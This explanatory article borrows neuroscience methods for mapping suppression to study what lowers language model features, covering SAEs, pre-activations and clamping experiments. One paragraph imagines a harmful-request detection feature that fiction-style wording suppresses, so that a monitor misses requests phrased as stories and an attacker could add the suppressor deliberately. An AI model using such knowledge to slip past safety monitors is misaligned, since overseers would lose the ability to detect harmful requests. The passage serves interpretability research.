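# Finding what suppresses language model features with receptive field mapping methods from neuroscience

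## Receptive fields, model features and why suppression is easy to miss

A feature of a language model is a quantity inside the network that has a value at every point in a text, high on some kinds of text and zero on most. Researchers usually describe a feature by the texts on which its value is highest. This leaves out suppression, which happens when an input lowers the value. Neurophysiologists, who record the electrical activity of nerve cells, had the same problem when they described visual neurons by the stimuli that excited them. They developed stimuli and analyses, part of receptive field mapping, that reveal what suppresses a neuron. Researchers have so far applied few of these methods to language models.

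### Spikes, firing rates and receptive fields

A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, called the membrane potential, and signals from other cells raise or lower it. When the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels on to other cells. A neuron's spikes all look much alike, so experimenters usually measure its response by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. Many neurons also fire without any stimulus. Experimenters use this spontaneous rate as a baseline, the response to a neutral input, and measure increases and decreases against it.

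A neuron's receptive field is the set of inputs that change its response, together with the direction of each change. An on-centre ganglion cell, one of the neurons that carry signals out of the eye, fires faster when light falls on a small patch of the retina and slower when light falls on the ring around it. The cell responds only mildly when light falls on both. A map that recorded only increases would show the patch and miss the ring.

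Suppression can lower a neuron's firing rate only if the neuron is already firing. Chen, Remington and Wang (2026), in *Behavioral engagement facilitates auditory neuron responses beyond their receptive fields*, recorded from the auditory cortex of marmoset monkeys while playing sounds from speakers all around the animal. One neuron fired spontaneously at 20 spikes per second, and its rate fell below that level for sounds from 18 locations. A neuron with a spontaneous rate near zero cannot show such a drop, however strongly its inputs suppress it. For some cells, Chen and colleagues therefore measured the membrane potential directly, with an electrode inside the cell. In one cell, these measurements showed that sounds from all 15 locations suppressed it. The cell fired no spikes in response to any of them, so from its spikes alone it would have seemed unaffected by sound.

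### Tokens, layers, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates these lists in a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts of a transformer layer. Attention moves information between token positions, and in the usual left-to-right model only from earlier tokens to later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which the next layer takes as input.

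The neurons of a language model sit inside the MLPs. Each one multiplies the numbers at its position by a set of weights, sums the products and adds a constant. The result is the pre-activation, and it can be negative. An activation function then converts it into the neuron's output. The original transformer used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, an operation known as rectification. (Many newer models use smoother functions that let some negative values through.)

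Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's activity at one place as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Given the activity *h* at a token, the SAE computes a list *z* = σ(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are learned weights and constants and σ is again an activation function. It then rebuilds *h* from *z*. The SAE is trained to copy *h* accurately, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps most entries of *z* at zero. Each entry has its own direction in the space of the model's activity. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give examples of entries that respond to Arabic text, citations in scientific papers and the Byzantine Empire.

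SAEs rectify too. Some use a plain ReLU. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each entry and set any pre-activation at or below it to zero. Top-k SAEs keep the *k* largest pre-activations at each token and set the rest to zero, so an entry can be zero just because others were larger.

Here, "feature" means either an MLP neuron or an SAE direction, since each gives one number per token. Neurons are worth including because they can explain a model's behavior as compactly as SAE features can. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 MLP neurons almost fully accounted for how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, and that an explanation using neurons needed no more units than one using SAE features. A feature's receptive field is the set of tokens, at the feature's own position and before it, that change its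 value, together with the direction of each change.

### How researchers label a feature

An SAE can have a million features, so a language model usually writes the labels. A researcher collects texts that activate a feature, prompts a language model to describe what they have in common, and checks whether another model can use the description to predict the feature's activity on new texts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) traces this procedure to work by Bills and colleagues on neurons in language models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) calls labelling features from their top-activating contexts the standard protocol.

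*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) draws each explanation from the 10 sentences with the highest activation and scores it against 10 random sentences on which the feature is inactive. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studies the crosscoder, a close relative of the SAE. Its labelling model receives 10 tokens with the highest activation and 15 with an activation of zero, each with five tokens of context on either side. The model is instructed to describe, in under 20 words, when the neuron is active, but not what makes it inactive.

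Top-activating examples tend to lack suppressors, because an input that lowers a feature's response also moves its text down the ranking. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) make this argument for image classifiers. They define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs only a negative weight from whatever detects the concept and some other input that keeps the neuron active when the concept is absent.

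Hesse and colleagues also built a small network by hand to test the point. One of its outputs rises with left-to-right motion and falls with right-to-left motion. The inputs that activated this output most contained only left-to-right motion, and a standard attribution method, which marks the parts of an input that matter for the output, also missed the right-to-left motion. Because the researchers had set the weights themselves, they knew what both methods had failed to find. The experiment concerns images, but the reasoning about selection applies to any unit that researchers describe by the inputs that activate it most.

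Inactive examples usually don't reveal suppression, because a feature's activation can be zero for many reasons, most often because the text contains nothing relevant. Suppose that a feature's trigger, the tokens that reliably activate it, appears together with a suppressor at one token in 10,000. Fifteen inactive tokens drawn at random would then include such a case about 0.15 per cent of the time. Even then, the labelling model would receive a zero like the other fourteen. With five tokens of context on either side, the example would also leave out a suppressor twenty tokens back.

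*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a fuller sample of ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the range of non-zero activations, with up to 32 preceding tokens. This sample includes weak responses, so it could include cases where a suppressor halves the response, but not cases where one silences the feature. For scoring, the same study adds "harder negatives", which are inactive texts on which a feature with a similar direction fires. Some of these may well contain both a trigger and a suppressor, but only by chance, and they are used after the label has been written.

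Readers also cannot work out what suppresses a feature from what its top examples lack, because those examples lack nearly everything. Hesse and colleagues raise a related objection to earlier methods that describe a neuron by a logical formula containing "not". In those formulas, "not" means that a concept and the neuron's activity do not overlap in a dataset, which can happen even if the concept does not lower the neuron's activity.

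### A toy feature

A feature with three inputs is enough to show the problem in full. Each input is present (1) or absent (0): a trigger *t*, a helper *c* and a suppressor *s*. The pre-activation is

2*t* + *c* − 2*s* − 1

and the response is that value or zero, whichever is larger. To have something in mind, let the feature respond to banks in the financial sense, with "bank" as the trigger, an earlier "loan" as the helper and an earlier "river" as the suppressor.

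| Inputs present | *t* | *c* | *s* | Pre-activation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| helper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| suppressor | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| trigger, helper | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| trigger, suppressor | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| helper, suppressor | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| trigger, helper, suppressor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

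Only two combinations give a response, 1 for the trigger alone and 2 for the trigger with the helper. The suppressor alone gives 0, the same as no input, although it lowers the pre-activation by 2. An experimenter who tried the inputs one at a time would conclude that the trigger matters and that the helper and suppressor do nothing. Looking at the top-activating examples would reveal the helper, which is present in every response of 2, but not the suppressor. To see the suppressor act, the experimenter has to add it to text that already contains the trigger, which lowers the response from 1 to 0.

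A labelling model shown the top examples would write something like "the word 'bank', especially near loans". If we read this label as predicting that the feature is active whenever *t* is present, it is correct for six of the eight rows. In the other two, *t* and *s* occur together, and the label predicts activity when there is none. How much this lowers the label's score depends on the test texts. If "river" comes before one "bank" in a hundred, a test on a few dozen random texts will probably miss this error.

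Errors of this kind matter once people rely on the feature. Tian and colleagues use the example of a feature for harmful requests, which should ideally be active on all of them. Suppose that wording typical of fiction suppressed it. A monitor that raises an alarm when the feature is active would then miss a harmful request written as a story, and its log would show the same zero as for a harmless request. Anyone who discovered the suppressor could add it on purpose. This case is hypothetical, but Tian and colleagues counted some real features that are inactive where their labels predict activity.

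They tested features of an SAE with a million entries, trained on the model Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten new texts resembling each feature's activating examples, and they recorded how often the feature responded. Of the 1,347 features whose labels predicted activity well on the standard test (interpretability scores of at least 0.9), 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts does not explain these failures, since human judges rated 79 per cent of a sample of the failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent for texts that did activate the feature.

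About 6 per cent of apparently well-labelled features fail to activate on at least half of what they seem to represent. This figure probably does not apply to SAE features in general, because Tian and colleagues first discarded rare features and those that often stopped activating on their own examples when the text was cut to ten tokens on either side. This filtering would tend to remove features that depend on distant context. The study also does not establish why the remaining features fail to activate. Suppression is one possible cause, and another is absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of the general one.

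### Where the analogy is loose

For both neurons and model features, researchers want to know which inputs change the response and in which direction. The conditions for finding out are very different, and mostly favour those studying models. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages, including the absence of recording noise, responses to as many stimuli as one likes, and neurons that don't change between experiments.

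Neurophysiologists have to account for noise in neurons' responses. *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex* analysed 154 neurons in anaesthetised cats and found that single neurons often fired differently each time the same film was shown, some much more variably than others. Experimenters average over repeats to reduce this noise; Chen and colleagues played most of their sounds between 5 and 10 times. A model feature, by contrast, returns the same value for the same text every time, up to rounding. If its value drops when a word changes, the drop is real for that pair of texts, even if it is small. The same word may not lower the feature in other texts, so a study of features still needs many texts, but not many repeats of each.

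Recording time is also scarce, so some neuroscientists now use a digital twin, a network trained to predict a recorded neuron's responses. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used twins to screen more than a million images per neuron, and lists its reliance on predicted responses as its main limitation. Researchers don't need a twin to study a language model, because they can run a million texts through the model itself.

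For most recorded neurons, nobody knows which cells connect to them, either. An exception is the dataset in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, which matches the responses of around 75,000 neurons in one mouse to an electron microscope reconstruction with half a billion synapses, the contacts between cells. Even there, people have checked the reconstruction of only some of the cells. Olah adds that a wiring diagram does not give the strength of each connection, or whether it excites or inhibits. A model's weights include all of this information, so anyone with the weights of the toy feature could read off the −2 without running the experiment. This is harder with a real feature, because its weights apply to the numbers in the residual stream, which many earlier components have already written to.

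An SAE feature is the product of a training run, unlike a biological neuron, which exists whether or not anyone records from it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that SAE features are not a unique way to divide up a model's activity, and that individual features can differ between independently trained SAEs even where the broader subspaces they occupy recur. A finding about what suppresses an SAE feature therefore applies, at least initially, only to that feature in that SAE. MLP neurons are more like biological neurons in this respect, because they are parts of the model itself and stay the same whichever SAE a researcher trains on it.

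## How neurophysiologists came to measure suppression

In the toy feature, the suppressor has a visible effect only in text that already contains the trigger, so a test for suppression has to include both. Physiologists studying vision took about fifty years to develop the same design for neurons, moving from single spots of light to pairs of spots and eventually to overlaid striped patterns.

### Lighting a receptor's neighbours

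Around 1940 the American physiologist Keffer Hartline recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve while moving a small spot of light over the retina, and noted where the spot made the fibre fire. Nelson, in *Visual Responses of Ganglion Cells*, calls this technique "spot mapping" and says it is still widely used. Hartline defined the receptive field as the area of retina that must receive light for the cell to discharge. This definition leaves out any area where light only keeps the cell from firing.

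Hartline measured suppression in a simpler eye, that of the horseshoe crab *Limulus*. Each unit of this eye, called an ommatidium, acts as one light receptor with its own nerve fibre. When light falls on one ommatidium alone, its fibre fires until the light goes off, and fires faster in brighter light, so experiments with one light did not reveal that the receptors affect each other. *Twenty-four visits to Stockholm*, Rockefeller University's history of its Nobel prizes, recounts that Hartline made a strange observation early on but did not really follow it up for nearly two decades, until the right instruments existed.

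Hartline, Wagner and Ratliff (1956), in *Inhibition in the Eye of Limulus*, shone a steady light on one ommatidium so that it fired at a constant rate, and then lit the ones around it. The rate fell steeply, partly recovered, and stayed below its original level until the neighbours' light went off. The drop was larger when the light on the neighbours was brighter, covered more of the eye or was closer to the recorded ommatidium. Cutting the nerve connections from the neighbours abolished the effect, so stray light was not the cause. They found no evidence that ommatidia excite one another, so lighting the neighbours of a silent ommatidium would have revealed no connection.

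A fixed light on the neighbours lowered the rate by roughly the same amount whether the ommatidium was firing quickly or slowly. The suppression was subtractive, as in the toy feature, where the suppressor always subtracts 2 from the pre-activation. A common measure, the suppression index, is one minus the ratio of the response with the suppressor to the response without it. The same subtraction therefore gives a larger index when the ommatidium is firing slowly. If the neighbours take away 5 spikes per second, the index is 0.125 for an ommatidium that would otherwise fire at 40 spikes per second and 0.5 for one that would otherwise fire at 10.

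### Two spots on the cat's retina

Kuffler (1953), in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, began with single spots of light on the cat's retina. In one ganglion cell, a spot 0.2 mm across in the middle of the receptive field made the cell fire while the light was on. The same spot half a millimetre away made it fire only after the light went out. All the fields Kuffler studied had a centre and a surround with opposite responses, but some cells had the reverse arrangement, with an "off" centre and an "on" surround.

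An "off" response suggests that the light had been suppressing the cell. But if the cell was silent while the light was on, its spikes can't show how strong the suppression was. Kuffler therefore projected two spots from separate lamps, one in the centre of an on-centre cell and one 0.6 mm away in the surround, and varied their brightness. When the central spot was strong, the "off" response to the outer spot disappeared and the response to the central spot shrank slightly. When he dimmed the central spot and brightened the outer one, the outer spot completely suppressed the "on" response. When both spots were strong, each reduced the response to the other.

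Two lamps also scatter more light inside the eye than one, which might have produced these results. To check, Kuffler shone both beams on the same place, and their effects added up, so the suppression depended on where the second spot fell. In many experiments he kept one spot fixed and moved the other around it "in the manner of a satellite", which mapped how different parts of the field interact.

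Single spots had also missed part of the field because, Kuffler inferred, the receptors connected to a cell are sparser in the surround, so a small spot there activates too few of them to make the cell fire. Fields mapped by where a spot made the cell fire were 0.8 to 2.0 mm across. Some cells with an "off" surround fired spontaneously, so Kuffler could instead map where a spot slowed or stopped their firing. Some fields then extended over 3 to 4 mm, although Kuffler did not consider these sizes reliable because of scattered light. Kuffler proposed widening Hartline's definition to include every area that excites or inhibits the cell, even if light there never makes it fire.

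However, many cells fired spontaneously at 20 to 30 spikes per second in darkness, which made it hard to find thresholds or notice changes in the pattern of firing. Kuffler did most of the mapping with some background light. Too much background light weakened the surround, and some cells then gave only "on" or only "off" responses wherever the spot fell. The surround reappeared when Kuffler dimmed the background.

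Horace Barlow published work on the frog's retina in the same year. He found that in cells that respond to light both coming on and going off, light in the outer part of the receptive field counteracted light in the centre. The effects added together in cells that respond only to light going off. *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, a recent review of retinal cells, cites both Barlow and Kuffler for the opposition between centre and surround in the receptive fields of ganglion cells.

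### The search for the best stimulus

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the cat's primary visual cortex in the late 1950s, and found that the spots that worked well in the retina had little effect there. One cell finally fired when they slid a glass slide into the projector and its edge cast a thin moving shadow. Many cells needed a bar or an edge at a particular angle. Hubel and Wiesel varied the stimulus's orientation, position, width and direction of movement until they found the combination that made the cell fire most. This preferred stimulus became the standard way to describe a cortical neuron.

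Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues worked in the same way. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) summarises their method as finding "what sort of stimulus causes the largest activity" in a nerve fibre. They then identified the aspect of that stimulus that mattered, meaning that changing anything else about it made little difference. Labelling a feature from its top-activating examples follows much the same logic.

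Hubel and Wiesel observed suppression. They found regions where light lowered a cell's firing, and cells that responded less when a bar was too long. But describing a cell by its preferred stimulus doesn't easily capture such findings. Researchers commonly plot a cell's response against the orientation of a bar, and for many cortical cells the curve falls to zero well before the bar is perpendicular to the preferred orientation. The curve is the same whether the bar at those orientations provides no input, provides input too weak to reach the cell's firing threshold, or inhibits the cell.

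A weaker response to a larger stimulus doesn't by itself show that a cell is suppressed by something separate from its receptive field. *Receptive fields and suppressive fields in the early visual system* (Carandini, 2004) discusses this problem for the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay between the eye and the cortex. By the early 1960s physiologists knew that enlarging a disk of light could reduce an LGN cell's response. But LGN cells, like those in the retina, have a centre and a surround, and a cell that just adds up light with positive weights in the centre and negative weights in the surround would also respond less to a larger disk. If the cell only computed this weighted sum, a dark patch would have the opposite effect to a light one. Levick, Cleland and Dubin found in 1972 that some of the suppression in LGN cells came equally from light and from dark. They proposed that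 each cell has, in addition to its receptive field, a suppressive field that changes how responsive the cell is without driving it.

### Suppression by a grating that evokes no response

To distinguish suppression from lack of drive in the cortex, experimenters began to lay one pattern over another. They mostly used gratings, which are parallel light and dark stripes whose orientation, contrast and width the experimenter chooses. One grating has the cell's preferred orientation and makes it fire. The other may evoke no response when shown alone, but it lowers the cell's response when added to the first. Physiologists call this cross-orientation suppression.

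Morrone, Burr and Maffei (1982) applied the method to anaesthetised cats in *Functional Implications of Cross-Orientation Inhibition of Cortical Visual Cells. I. Neurophysiological Evidence*. A grating at right angles to the preferred one significantly reduced the firing rate, typically more in simple cells than in complex cells. (Simple cells have separate regions for light and dark, while complex cells respond to a suitable edge almost anywhere in the field.) Every orientation outside the range that excited the cell had a comparable effect, and so did a wide range of stripe widths. Single cortical cells respond to much narrower ranges of orientation and stripe width, so Morrone and colleagues suggested that the inhibition comes from a pool of many cells.

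Morrone and colleagues also found that simple cells responded to one-dimensional noise, which consists of random stripes, but that cross-orientation inhibition prevented them from responding to comparable two-dimensional noise. The two-dimensional pattern contains the orientation that excites the cell along with all the others that suppress it. The researchers proposed that this inhibition makes simple cells selective for the contours of objects.

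When the second grating is close to the preferred orientation, it also excites the cell, so the firing rate mixes excitation and suppression. Bonds (1989), in *Role of Inhibition in the Specification of Orientation Selectivity*, dealt with this by drifting the gratings at different rates. A simple cell fires in rhythm with the passing stripes. If the preferred grating (the base) drifts at two stripes per second and the added grating (the mask) drifts at another rate, Fourier analysis can pick out the part of the firing that follows the base. A drop in that part is suppression, even if the mask also makes the cell fire at the mask's rate.

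Bonds's later overview, *Dual Inhibitory Mechanisms for Definition of Receptive Field Characteristics*, reports organised suppression in about two thirds of the 52 cells. The amount of suppression varied widely and tended to be greater in simple cells and in cells with narrow orientation tuning. Even weak masks could reduce the response, as the lowest contrast at which a mask did so was within a factor of about 1.3 to 2 of the lowest contrast that could excite the cell.

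Most of the suppression depended little on the mask's orientation and was present even when the mask had the preferred orientation, so Bonds considered "cross-orientation inhibition" a misleading name. An experimenter who tested only masks at right angles to the preferred orientation would have measured a real drop in response and wrongly concluded that this orientation was special. The same could happen with a language model feature if someone tested only the suppressor they had in mind.

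### Divisive normalization

Bonds also varied the contrast of the base and found that the mask shifted the whole curve of response against contrast to the right. Because contrast was plotted on a logarithmic scale, this shift means that the mask acted as if it divided the contrast of the base by a constant. Hartline and colleagues had instead found subtraction in the horseshoe crab.

David Heeger's paper of 1992, *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, explained such effects with a model in which cortical cells inhibit one another, so that each cell's response is scaled by the contrast of the stimulus. Versions of the model differ in detail. Carandini's divides the output of the receptive field by a constant plus the local contrast. For two gratings, the local contrast is the square root of the sum of their squared contrasts. If the mask does not drive the cell at all, the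 response is

*R* = *g* × *c*<sub>test</sub> / (*c*<sub>50</sub> + √(*c*<sub>test</sub>² + *c*<sub>mask</sub>²))

where *c*<sub>test</sub> and *c*<sub>mask</sub> are the contrasts of the preferred grating and the mask, *g* sets the scale, and *c*<sub>50</sub> is the contrast at which the preferred grating alone produces half of *g*. The mask appears only in the denominator. Shown alone, it gives a response of zero.

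If *g* is 100 spikes per second and *c*<sub>50</sub> is 10 per cent, a preferred grating at 30 per cent contrast produces 100 × 30 / (10 + 30) = 75 spikes per second. Adding a mask at 40 per cent contrast raises the local contrast from 30 to √(30² + 40²) = 50 per cent, and the response falls to 100 × 30 / (10 + 50) = 50 spikes per second. The table shows the responses to weaker and stronger preferred gratings with the same mask.

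| Contrast of preferred grating | Response alone | Response with mask | Suppression index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 47 | 18 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 75 | 50 | 0.33 |
| 96% | 91 | 84 | 0.07 |

A mask that removes almost two thirds of the response to a faint grating hardly affects the response to a strong one. This suppression is therefore hardest to detect with the stimulus that makes the cell fire most. Testing the same suppressor on triggers of several strengths avoids this problem and can help distinguish divisive from subtractive suppression.

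The model also accounts for the way responses saturate as contrast rises. With the values above, raising the contrast of a lone grating from 10 to 100 per cent raises the response from 50 to 91, a factor of 1.8. Carandini reports a factor of about two for LGN cells, where a weighted sum would predict ten. In one LGN cell, the parameters that fitted this saturation and the effect of masks also predicted how the response changed with the size of the grating, although the researchers let one overall responsiveness factor vary between data sets. The formula does not identify the circuit responsible. For the LGN, Carandini lists mechanisms in the retina, circuits in the thalamus and feedback from the cortex as possible sources.

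Language models have comparable mechanisms. Most transformers rescale the numbers at each position by their overall size before the MLP uses them, so text that adds a large amount to the residual stream can reduce the input to an unrelated neuron. In a top-k SAE, an entry can drop to zero because other entries have grown. Either mechanism could make many unrelated words look like suppressors of the same feature.

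### Suppression tuned to particular stimuli

Some suppression is more specific than this, so listing a cell's suppressors can help characterize that individual cell. In some of Bonds's sharply tuned simple cells, masks suppressed the response most at orientations near the edge of the range that excited the cell, which narrowed that range further. Carandini also describes suppression from outside a cortical cell's receptive field that is strongest when the surrounding grating has the same orientation as the central one, and absent when the two are at right angles.

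The evidence is clearer for spatial frequency, the fineness of the stripes. Bauman and Bonds used the same design but kept both gratings at the preferred orientation and varied the fineness of the mask's stripes. About 75 per cent of the cells showed suppression that depended on spatial frequency. For instance, fine stripes reduced the responses of cells that preferred coarse ones. In 40 of 42 cases the suppression sharpened the cell's existing preference, and the researchers found nothing similar in the LGN. Some cortical cells showed no suppression, which Bonds takes as evidence that the effect was not an artefact of the stimulus.

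Bonds argues that broad and specific suppression have separate physiological origins, based on the way cortical cells group their spikes into bursts. In 59 cells, Bonds lowered the firing rate either by reducing the contrast of a grating or by turning it away from the preferred orientation. At the same firing rate, bursts were shorter when the grating was turned than when its contrast was reduced, but the number of bursts per second did not differ. This evidence for two mechanisms is indirect, because Bonds compared changes to a single grating, not the effects of different masks. This burst analysis also has no direct counterpart for a feature, because a feature's activation at a token is a single number. Researchers would have to look at the feature's inputs to distinguish two causes of the same activation.

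Normalization can account for some specific suppression if the cells in the pool are weighted unequally, but a pool that weights all orientations equally cannot produce the peaks that Bonds found near the edge of a cell's range. More recent work with digital twins has found specific suppression in natural images too. To test whether "river" specifically suppresses a feature's response to "bank", the experimenter would also need to add other words of similar strength, much as Bonds tried masks at many orientations, and check whether "river" lowers the response more than they do.

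### Activating the cell first

In all these experiments, the cell was already active, or a stimulus was activating it, when the experimenter added the stimulus under test. The same design for a language model feature needs four texts: one with the trigger alone, one with the candidate suppressor alone, one with both, and one with neither. The text with neither gives the baseline. The text with only the candidate shows whether the candidate also activates the feature, which Bonds had to find out by drifting the gratings at different rates. This is a proposal by analogy, and the vision experiments don't show how often it will reveal suppression in text.

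A stimulus can continue to suppress a cell's response after the stimulus has ended. Kuffler found that light on an "on" area could still suppress an "off" response for some time after the light had gone out. Bonds measured the responses of 36 cortical cells to a series of contrasts that rose and then fell, and the response to a given contrast was always smaller if a higher one had come before it. Experiments usually presented stimuli in random order, which had averaged this effect away.

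A language model carries nothing over from one text to the next, but within a text, earlier tokens can affect later ones. "Activating first" refers to the logic of the experiment rather than the order of the words, because in a left-to-right model "river" has to come before "bank" to change the feature's value at "bank".

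## Choosing a signal that can show a decrease

An experimenter has to decide which number to record before choosing any texts. The toy feature's response is 0 both when no input is present and when only the suppressor is present, but its pre-activation is −1 in the first case and −3 in the second, so only the pre-activation shows the suppression. Recording it is like placing an electrode inside a cell, which let Chen and colleagues see suppression in a neuron that fired no spikes. Recording pre-activations is much easier than recording inside a cell, because a language model computes them for all its neurons whenever it processes a text.

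### The value before the activation function

With pre-activations, an experimenter could work out the whole toy feature by trying its inputs one at a time. The trigger raises the value from −1 to 1, the helper raises it to 0 and the suppressor lowers it to −3, so the weights are 2, 1 and −2. The rectified response understates the suppressor's effect even when the trigger is present. Adding the suppressor then lowers the rectified response by 1, from 1 to 0, but lowers the pre-activation by 2, from 1 to −1.

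Testing a real feature still requires texts that contain the trigger, because attention in a transformer has to carry information about "river" to the position of "bank", and how much it carries can depend on both words. "River" might lower the feature at "bank" but have no effect when a different word is in that position. The design with four texts (trigger, candidate suppressor, both, neither) is therefore still useful, and measuring the pre-activation makes all four informative. In the toy feature, the suppressor lowers the pre-activation by 2 with or without the trigger. If the two drops differed in a real feature, some earlier part of the model would be combining the words. Because the pre-activation is a sum, researchers can also split it into positive and negative contributions from earlier components.

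A pre-activation shows suppression only if it is below the feature's baseline, which may itself be negative. The toy feature's baseline is −1, its value with no input. For a real feature, the baseline has to come from neutral texts. The suppression index doesn't suit pre-activations because it is a ratio and the zero point of pre-activations is arbitrary. For the toy feature, the index would be 1 − (−1/1) = 2, or 200 per cent suppression. The difference between two pre-activations is easier to interpret.

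Recording the activation as well as the pre-activation helps explain why an SAE entry's activation is zero. Suppose an entry in a JumpReLU SAE has a threshold of 3, and adding a word lowers its pre-activation from 3.2 to 2.9. The activation falls from 3.2 to 0, so a small decrease looks like complete suppression. In a top-k SAE, if the activation falls to 0 but the pre-activation stays the same, the cause is competition from other entries.

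Another option is the projection, which measures how far the model's activity extends along the feature's direction. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) used projections to find features that track a token's distance from the start of its sentence, paragraph or context. They preferred projections to JumpReLU activations because they expected the direction to carry this information even below the threshold.

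The projection and the pre-activation can change differently because they use different weights. An SAE detects a feature with its encoder weights and rebuilds the model's activity from the feature with its decoder weights, and Sun and colleagues projected onto the decoder direction. A word that adds activity at right angles to this direction leaves the projection unchanged but may still lower the pre-activation. The pre-activation is therefore the better signal for finding what suppresses the feature, while the projection is better for finding what reduces the model's activity along the decoder direction.

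### Negative values under ReLU, GELU and SiLU

Whether a drop below zero affects the rest of the model depends on the activation function. A ReLU outputs 0 for both −1 and −3, so later layers cannot distinguish them. GELU and SiLU (also called Swish) are smoother functions used in newer models. SiLU multiplies the pre-activation *x* by 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>), and GELU multiplies it by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *x*. The table shows the toy feature's output with each function.

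| Inputs present | Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| suppressor | −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |
| trigger | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| trigger, suppressor | −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |

With SiLU, the suppressor alone raises the output from −0.27 to −0.14, even though it lowers the pre-activation. The same happens with GELU, because both functions reach a minimum (about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU) and then rise towards zero as the pre-activation falls further. An experimenter who recorded only the output could mistake a suppressor for an input that excites the neuron. Two different pre-activations can also give the same output. For example, SiLU turns both −0.5 and −2.5 into about −0.19.

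An SAE, by contrast, is not part of the model, so when its activation function sets a feature to zero, the activity *h* that the SAE takes as input is unaffected. If a feature's pre-activation falls from −1 to −3, *h* must have changed, and later layers receive that change even though the SAE outputs zero for the feature in both cases. Researchers have to intervene in the model to find out whether the change affects what the model does.

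### Clamping negative values in real models

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, intervened on MLP neurons in this way. They chose the neurons whose pre-activations on ordinary text differ most from a bell curve, which they call Wasserstein neurons. These neurons tend to give very different values to similar inputs. In models with GELU or SiLU, much of the difference from a bell curve is below zero. They found less of a difference there in OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, as expected if later layers cannot use differences between negative values.

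In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base, they took the top 1 per cent of neurons by this measure and set their negative pre-activations to zero, leaving positive ones unchanged. Since SiLU of zero is zero, a clamped neuron contributed nothing wherever its pre-activation would have been negative.

Damage to a model tends to lower its scores on many tests, so a drop in grammar scores alone would be weak evidence of an effect specific to grammar. Kong and colleagues therefore used two controls. In the first, they clamped the same number of randomly chosen neurons, which hardly changed the scores. In the second, they clamped neurons, starting with those closest to a bell curve, until perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen as much as in the main experiment. This took about 40 per cent of the neurons in Llama, 50 per cent in Mistral and 20 per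 cent in Qwen.

The researchers tested grammar with two collections of sentence pairs, TSE and BLiMP. The sentences in each pair are almost identical, but only one is grammatical. A model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Eight other benchmarks covered science questions, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness, and the last column below shows their mean score.

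| Model | Neurons clamped | TSE | BLiMP | Eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 84.4 | 81.2 | 73.8 |
| | top 1% | 55.2 | 77.5 | 69.9 |
| | matched control | 85.9 | 81.5 | 63.3 |
| Mistral | none | 84.6 | 83.3 | 73.2 |
| | top 1% | 54.6 | 77.9 | 72.3 |
| | matched control | 87.2 | 82.8 | 65.1 |
| Qwen | none | 84.8 | 82.5 | 74.9 |
| | top 1% | 78.6 | 80.6 | 72.9 |
| | matched control | 82.4 | 81.3 | 73.2 |

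Clamping 1 per cent of neurons brought Llama and Mistral close to guessing on TSE, while the matched control slightly improved their scores. On the eight other benchmarks, the control did far more harm. Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation, meaning that two kinds of damage each mainly impair a different ability. The grammar tests are therefore not simply more sensitive to damage in general.

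The evidence is weaker for Qwen. Its TSE score fell by only 6 points, and clamping the top 1 per cent lowered its average on the other benchmarks slightly more than the control did. BLiMP scores also fell by only about 2 to 5 points in all three models.

In another test, the researchers reversed the sign of the negative outputs but kept their size. Doing this to the top 2 per cent of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, a larger increase than removing the same neurons' positive values caused. The damage must come mainly from reversing the sign, since the sizes did not change.

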